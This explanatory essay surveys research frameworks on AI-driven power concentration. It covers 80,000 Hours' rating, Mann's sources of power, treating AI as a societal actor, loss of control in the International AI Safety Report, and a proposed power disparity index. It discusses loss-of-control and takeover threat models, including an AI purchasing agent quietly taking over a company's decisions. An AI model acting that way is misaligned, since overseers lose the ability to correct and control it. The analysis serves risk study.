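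Multiplying such figures would not give a probability of lasting control, because the steps affect one another and some of the most important, such as whether courts would become unable to enforce their orders, have no published estimate.

### What a "highest priority" rating means

80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating. The rating combines the scale of a problem, how neglected it is and how solvable it seems, so it is not an estimate of likelihood. A problem with a 2% chance of happening and 30 people working on it could rank above one with a 10% chance and 10,000 people, because one more person might make a bigger difference to the first.

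80,000 Hours thinks extreme power concentration is likely enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed, though it gives no probability of its own. It calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", including AI replacing workers and feedback loops giving some developers a large lead. The experts it consulted disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or damage to public understanding matters most. The answer affects how much control of compute, electricity and data matters. Someone worried mainly about economic forces has reason to watch who owns the data centres, while someone worried about coups has more reason to watch who commands military AI.

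The organisation is just as unsure how solvable the problem is, because so few people have tried to solve it. It is somewhat encouraged that many powerful people would lose out if power became concentrated, and it thinks audits for hidden loyalties look feasible. But it warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and, in September 2025, only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Even so, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Badly planned work could backfire, for example by giving ambitious people ideas about seizing power or by starting a scramble for it.

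Formation Research, a start-up research organisation, studies how long concentrated power could last. Its founder claims that AI could make totalitarian rule, coups and extreme power concentration more stable, harmful and widespread, according to *Alfie Lamerton*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Someone could accept this claim about severity and still think such events very unlikely.

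### Where the inputs fit in

Akimitsu finds that research on concentration in AI mostly examines the models, although concentration is worse further up the supply chain. He cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. On this account, control of an input is a cause of power concentration. The OECD finds that developers have repeatedly challenged one another for the lead in AI models, but it expects concentrated compute, data and skills to pose a growing risk to competition.

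The sociologist Michael Mann's theory of power helps explain why owning an input might not be enough. Mann identified four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as when a billionaire finances a political party, but different people usually hold each one. The Texas governor, for instance, has political power over data centres that other people own.

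In Mann's model, AI could bring together all four sources of power: economic, military, ideological and political. As AI replaces workers, income shifts to the owners of chips and other capital. Autonomous weapons let a commander use force without soldiers, and persuasive models let their operators influence what people believe. Those who hold these three kinds of power can then use them to gain political power.

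This application of the model assumes that AI does what its operators want. The assumption makes it easier to study what people might do with obedient AI, but it rules out AI systems holding power themselves. The application therefore can't provide evidence that people would stay in charge.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and firms. An AI system qualifies if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to plan around what it does and cannot easily bypass it. It doesn't need to be conscious or have legal rights. Lawyers and regulators already treat companies as actors without supposing that a company has a mind.

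Their list of AI's economic powers includes directing the flow of resources, making purchases autonomously and running marketplaces for agents. They list ownership of infrastructure under firms and market regulation under the state, so AI systems in this scheme manage inputs without owning them or regulating their markets.

The test for being an actor is quite easy to pass. The software that dispatches electricity in Texas arguably passes, because generators have to respond to it and operators cannot work without it, yet it has no aims of its own. The test is good for identifying systems that people depend on, but not for identifying which of them could resist people.

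Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also think that AI's authority is fragile, because it comes from the people who rely on AI systems. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students who could not sit their exams during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. But the government could do this because teachers had made their own assessments. A grid operator with no other way to balance supply and demand might have to keep using its software even after losing all trust in it.

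The frameworks also differ in whether control of the inputs leads to power or is itself the result.

| Framework | Role of control over inputs | Can AI systems hold power? |
|---|---|---|
| Stead and Hobbs | Cause: uneven access to compute is one route to power | They focus on people and institutions that AI empowers |
| 80,000 Hours | Amplifier: more compute lets a group run more AI workers | Yes, but other profiles cover this |
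| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Close to the outcome: fewer actors control AI capabilities | Yes, but mainly as a misalignment risk |
| Mann's model applied to AI | Cause: compute is a source of economic power | No, by assumption |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Outcome: AI systems come to direct resources | Yes |

The experts in the Delphi survey mentioned economies of scale in compute as one reason power centralisation would be hard to prevent. Yet they rated infrastructure providers, which supply compute or data, as among the least vulnerable to AI risks and gave them comparatively little responsibility for addressing those risks. If control of the inputs is an important route to power, the panel seems to have given these providers too little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues note that the survey should probably have rated compute suppliers and data suppliers separately.

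The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. This edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It has sections on loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy but none on power concentration, although one of the forewords mentions it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report describes wide disagreement about loss of control, which some experts consider implausible. In the report, loss of control means that an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, which it could do without controlling the supply of compute, electricity or data. A scenario in which people lose their jobs, then their influence over companies, and finally control of the data centres would span several of the report's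 sections.

### Measuring power instead of predicting it

Researchers could also track how power is shifting now. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index, which has no data yet, would do this for universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. It would measure the power that one actor has over another, following the political scientist Robert Dahl.

In this design, chips, data and money are "bases" of power, which have no effect until someone uses them. The index would also record how an actor uses them, which of the other side's choices the actor can influence, how much the actor changes the probability of each choice, and what both sides give up as a result.

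For example, suppose a cloud company wants a hospital group to accept weaker privacy terms. There would be a 10% chance of the group agreeing if it could switch providers for free, but the chance is 80% because switching would cost $6 million. The company's power over this choice is the difference, 70 percentage points. If new rules cut the switching cost to $1 million and the chance of agreement to 30%, the company's power falls to 20 points. Figures on chip ownership would not show this change, because the company still owns as many chips as before.

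Someone would have to estimate those probabilities for thousands of relationships. The designers suggest using panels of experts to choose the indicators, and the V-Dem project already relies on experts to measure democracy worldwide. The four groups are also too broad to show who controls the inputs, since the technology sector includes both Nvidia and start-ups that struggle to buy its chips. The designers accept that the final version may need to divide the groups further.

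The index does not include AI systems among its actors, so if an AI purchasing agent at a cloud company gradually took over the company's decisions, the index would count the agent's growing power as the company's. Detecting this change would require other indicators, such as the share of purchases that nobody reviews and how often managers succeed in overruling the agent.

### How much weight the assessments can bear

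Much of this research comes from a small group of people. An earlier profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on one paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson and Hadshar, two of that paper's three authors, were also in the writing group for the International AI Safety Report. So were Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Parra-Orlandoni co-wrote the Delphi study. When these publications agree, they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. However, sceptics also contributed to the international report, with Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan among its senior advisers.

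Researchers also rely heavily on invented scenarios, such as the Apex merger and the production web. A scenario can show that a sequence of events makes sense, but each added detail makes that exact sequence less likely. If a scenario requires five events, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 17% chance. The overall danger could still be higher, because many other scenarios might end the same way, but nobody has a reliable way to count them.

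*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish a catastrophe, so an account of one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The Apex story only partly meets this standard, because it doesn't explain why rival companies fail to offer the government better advice. In the CFR survey, only 5% of respondents expected courts and regulators to keep pace with AI, but neither survey covered whether anyone could reverse a concentration of power once it had happened.

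Many of the more alarming assessments also assume fast progress. That assumption has become more plausible for software since the Delphi panel answered in 2025, because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The finding is much weaker evidence of how soon robots could build power plants or chip factories. The panel also looked only five years ahead, so its answers would miss most of a gradual loss of control that took decades.

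Forecasters could give more useful answers to narrower questions. For example, they could estimate the chance that one company will own more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030 (Google owned about a quarter at the end of 2025). They could then estimate the chance that such a company would successfully defy a court order about how to use that compute. Anyone could check the answer to the first question, and the second would distinguish a dominant company from one that nobody could control.
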